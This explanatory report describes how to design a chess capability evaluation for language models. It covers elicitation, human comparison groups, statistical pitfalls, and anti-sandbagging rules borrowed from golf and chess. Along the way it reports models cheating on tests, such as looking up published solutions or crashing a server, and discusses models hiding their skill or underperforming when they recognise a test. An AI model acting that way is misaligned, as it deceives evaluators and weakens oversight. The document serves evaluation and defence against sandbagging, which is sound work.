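Publishing each kind of failure separately lets readers decide for themselves how to score it. Generality Labs, which audits benchmarks, recommended this to Epoch AI in October 2026 after finding that several versions of Claude often used up their budget on a chess puzzle without submitting a move. Epoch AI's new version prompts a model to answer immediately when its budget runs out, and records that it ran out. Content filters blocked only 25 of the first 14,800 attempts, so they can hardly have affected the overall scores.

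The plan also needs a rule for cheating. The US standards agency, NIST, built a tool to search its records of past tests and found models that had looked up published solutions and others that had crashed a server instead of exploiting the weakness the test was about. In this plan, a win with help from a chess engine counts as a loss when the tester is judging the claim "it can". For the claim "it cannot", the tester closes the loophole and replays the game. Software searches the record of every game for signs of cheating, and a person reads the suspicious ones along with a random sample of the rest.

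### An opponent who studies the model

After the main match, another player receives all the game records and 40 hours of practice against the model, then plays 50 new games against it. This player should also be rated about 1900, because a grandmaster would probably win without finding any particular weakness.

If the model scored 60% in the main match but only 10% against the prepared player, the original claim would still hold, because the model could still beat strong club players who hadn't studied it. But the result would disprove a broader claim that it plays at club strength against anyone. If the prepared player found no weakness, the tester should report the 40 hours and what access the player had.

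The tester also plays some games with unusual positions or rules. One set could use Chess960, which shuffles the pieces behind the pawns, and another could use an invented rule, such as a ban on captures by knights. These games don't count towards the main result, because a person can be a strong club player without being good at variants. They separately test whether the model can work out what to do when remembered games are less help. People also play worse under strange rules, so some human players need to try the same variants for comparison.

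### Recruiting human players

Engines with known ratings are convenient opponents, but the claim being tested is about play against people. The creator of the volunteer-run leaderboard expects language models to do worse against humans than their ratings suggest, because people are better than engines at finding and exploiting regular weaknesses. If the engine games and the human games disagree, the conclusion should therefore be based on the human games.

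*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risks. A developer that follows it and compares a model with people reports how many people took part, their qualifications, how it recruited them, what resources they could use and how their test differed from the model's. A developer without a human comparison explains why one would have been unsuitable or impractical.

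The human comparison for Epoch AI's chess puzzles shows why these details matter. A player rated 2265 solved 10 of 20 puzzles, while one rated 2035 solved 15, a difference that could easily be luck. One of the five players had only an online rating, and another accidentally saw an engine's solution to a puzzle, which Epoch AI excluded. Average time per puzzle ranged from 2 to 6.8 minutes among the four players who reported it, so some may have tried harder than others. Epoch AI disclosed these limitations, so readers can take them into account.

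For the chess match, the tester recruits 25 players through clubs and has each play four games, for a total of 100. The number of players matters as much as the number of games, because players with the same rating differ in strength. If their true strengths typically vary by 80 points, the average of four players would typically be off by 40 points and the average of 25 by 16.

The players should have established ratings, which US Chess bases on more than 25 games. They play under supervision so that nobody consults an engine. Each player has 30 minutes, which is long enough to count as regular chess. A bonus for each win gives them a reason to try.

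### Making a serious effort to get a win

If the model misses the pass mark, the tester can't yet conclude that it is unable to beat a club player, because better elicitation (the methods used to draw out a model's abilities) might raise its score. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, cites research in which better elicitation improved results as much as using 5 to 20 times more computing power in training. The Institute's researchers start from a baseline, run a pilot study and report the methods that failed as well as those that worked.

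Under METR's guidelines, testers improve the set-up on one group of tasks and keep another group for the final test. On the first group, they fix all the spurious failures and work on the main causes of the rest. They can stop when those causes are gone, or after dealing with the five biggest if new ones keep appearing. At the end, they declare that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically. Ideally, another team then tries to prove them wrong.

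For chess, the practice tasks would be games from openings that don't appear in the main match. The tester would try several prompts and ways of presenting the board, including a bare game record for the model to continue. The tester could then train the model further on a limited number of good games, say 1,000. One demonstration was enough to restore hidden skills in the auditing experiment, but training on games can also teach the model a skill it didn't have.

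METR described its recommendations, part of a collection labeled version 0.1, as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses" and had not yet used them in a full evaluation. METR warns that the method can underestimate a model's abilities if an easily fixed limitation doesn't show up as a specific failure, and overestimate them if the tester wrongly treats a real failure as spurious.

Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to a similar effort. The code is voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it, and xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter.

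That chapter, published in July 2025, requires signatories to use state-of-the-art elicitation and to minimise the risk that a model deceives its testers. Its definition of deception includes recognising a test and underperforming on it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the practices of eight developers with these requirements. One requirement is that elicitation must match what people likely to misuse the model could achieve, since less skilled testers would understate the danger.

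The chapter also suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations. When METR tested OpenAI's o1, ten days were apparently too few to fix the model's spurious failures, and METR couldn't put a confident upper limit on its abilities.

NIST published draft guidance on automated tests in January 2026 and took comments until 31 March, according to its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The International Network's July guide builds on that draft. It doesn't fully cover tests in which a model acts over many steps, although it describes many of its practices as useful there too.

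The tester can also test the elicitation procedure. METR suggests running it on a password-locked model and checking that the lock makes no difference to the final score. If the tester builds ten locked models that play above 1900 with the password, and the procedure restores the skill in all ten, it probably has less than a 26% chance of missing a hidden skill of this kind.

In the earlier example of a chess program that might be carefully hiding its strength, a failed attempt with this tested procedure would lower the probability that the program is strong from about 9% to about 2.5%. But that assumes the program hides its skill much as the locked models do, which the tester can't know.

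### How golf and chess handle hidden skill

Sports organisers have long dealt with players who lose on purpose. In golf, a handicap gives weaker players an allowance so that they can compete with stronger ones. A golfer who deliberately plays badly in ordinary rounds can earn an unfair allowance for an important one. The US Golf Association bases handicaps on the best 8 of a player's last 20 scores, according to its *5 Things to Know About the WHS* (2022).

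Suppose a golfer who normally takes 80 strokes deliberately takes 95 in half of 20 rounds. The average rises to 87.5, but the eight best scores, which determine the handicap, are all still 80. Real scores vary, so choosing the best eight from only 10 honest rounds would raise the handicap a little. The rules also limit how much one terrible hole can count. An exceptional score automatically lowers the handicap, and the USGA (2022) limits how far a handicap can rise.

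US Chess uses rating floors. Glickman and Doan explain that a player's floor is their highest established rating minus 200, rounded down to the next hundred, so a player who once reached 1941 can't fall below 1700. These floors run from 1200 to 2100. Prizes can also set a floor. Someone who wins $4,000 in a section for players rated under 1800 gets a floor of 1800 and can't enter that section again.

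In a US Chess forum thread, *Is sandbagging against the rules?*, one contributor noted that it is hard to tell a player who is having a bad day from one who is losing on purpose. Another thought that rating floors, which work without proof of intent, were probably the main tool against sandbagging.

A tester can treat a model the same way. Once a version has passed the 200-game match, its later losses don't cancel the evidence that it can beat club players. Floors don't help with a player who has never shown the skill, though. The prize rule works because a cheating player has to win eventually to profit, but a model may have no such reason to win.

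Floors also make it harder to find suitable human opponents. Someone who once reached 2150 has a floor of 1900 and may now play far below 1900, so the tester should leave out anyone whose rating is at its floor.

### Reporting the best result and the average

The golf rule of scoring by best results makes more sense applied to set-ups than to single games. Testers can run each set-up over many games and take the best set-up's results as the estimate of what the model can do. If they instead counted the best eight of 20 chess games, any program that won 40% of the 20 would score eight wins out of eight, even against weak opponents.

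Picking the best of several prompts can make a model look stronger than it is. Suppose a tester tries 20 prompts for 20 games each, and the model's true chance of winning is 50% with every prompt. There is about a 70% chance that at least one prompt wins 14 or more games. A score of 14 out of 20 corresponds to a lead of about 147 rating points, which in this case would be due entirely to luck. The International Network warns that elicitation can overfit in this way, and asks testers to record every change they make to a set-up, why they made it and what effect it had.

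A tester can avoid this by using the practice games only to choose the set-up, then playing the 200-game match with new openings. If all the prompts were equally good, the chosen one's score would fall back to about 50%. A tester who runs the final match with five set-ups and reports the best result has about a 10% chance of passing a model that is only equal to its opponents, compared with 2% with one set-up. Raising the pass mark from 115 to 119 brings the chance back to about 2%.

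The average matters to people who will use the model without choosing the best set-up. If the model scores 65% with the best prompt and 30% with a typical one, both figures belong in the report. The 65% is better evidence of what the model can do, and the 30% is closer to what an ordinary user would see.

For some tasks, the best of several attempts is the right measure. Testers sometimes report "pass@5", the chance of at least one success in five attempts. A model that succeeds 20% of the time has a pass@5 of 67% if its attempts are independent. This figure is relevant to an attacker who can try five times and recognise a success. But a chess player who loses the first game of a match can't replace it with a later win, so the claim about beating club players has to be based on the score over all 200 games.
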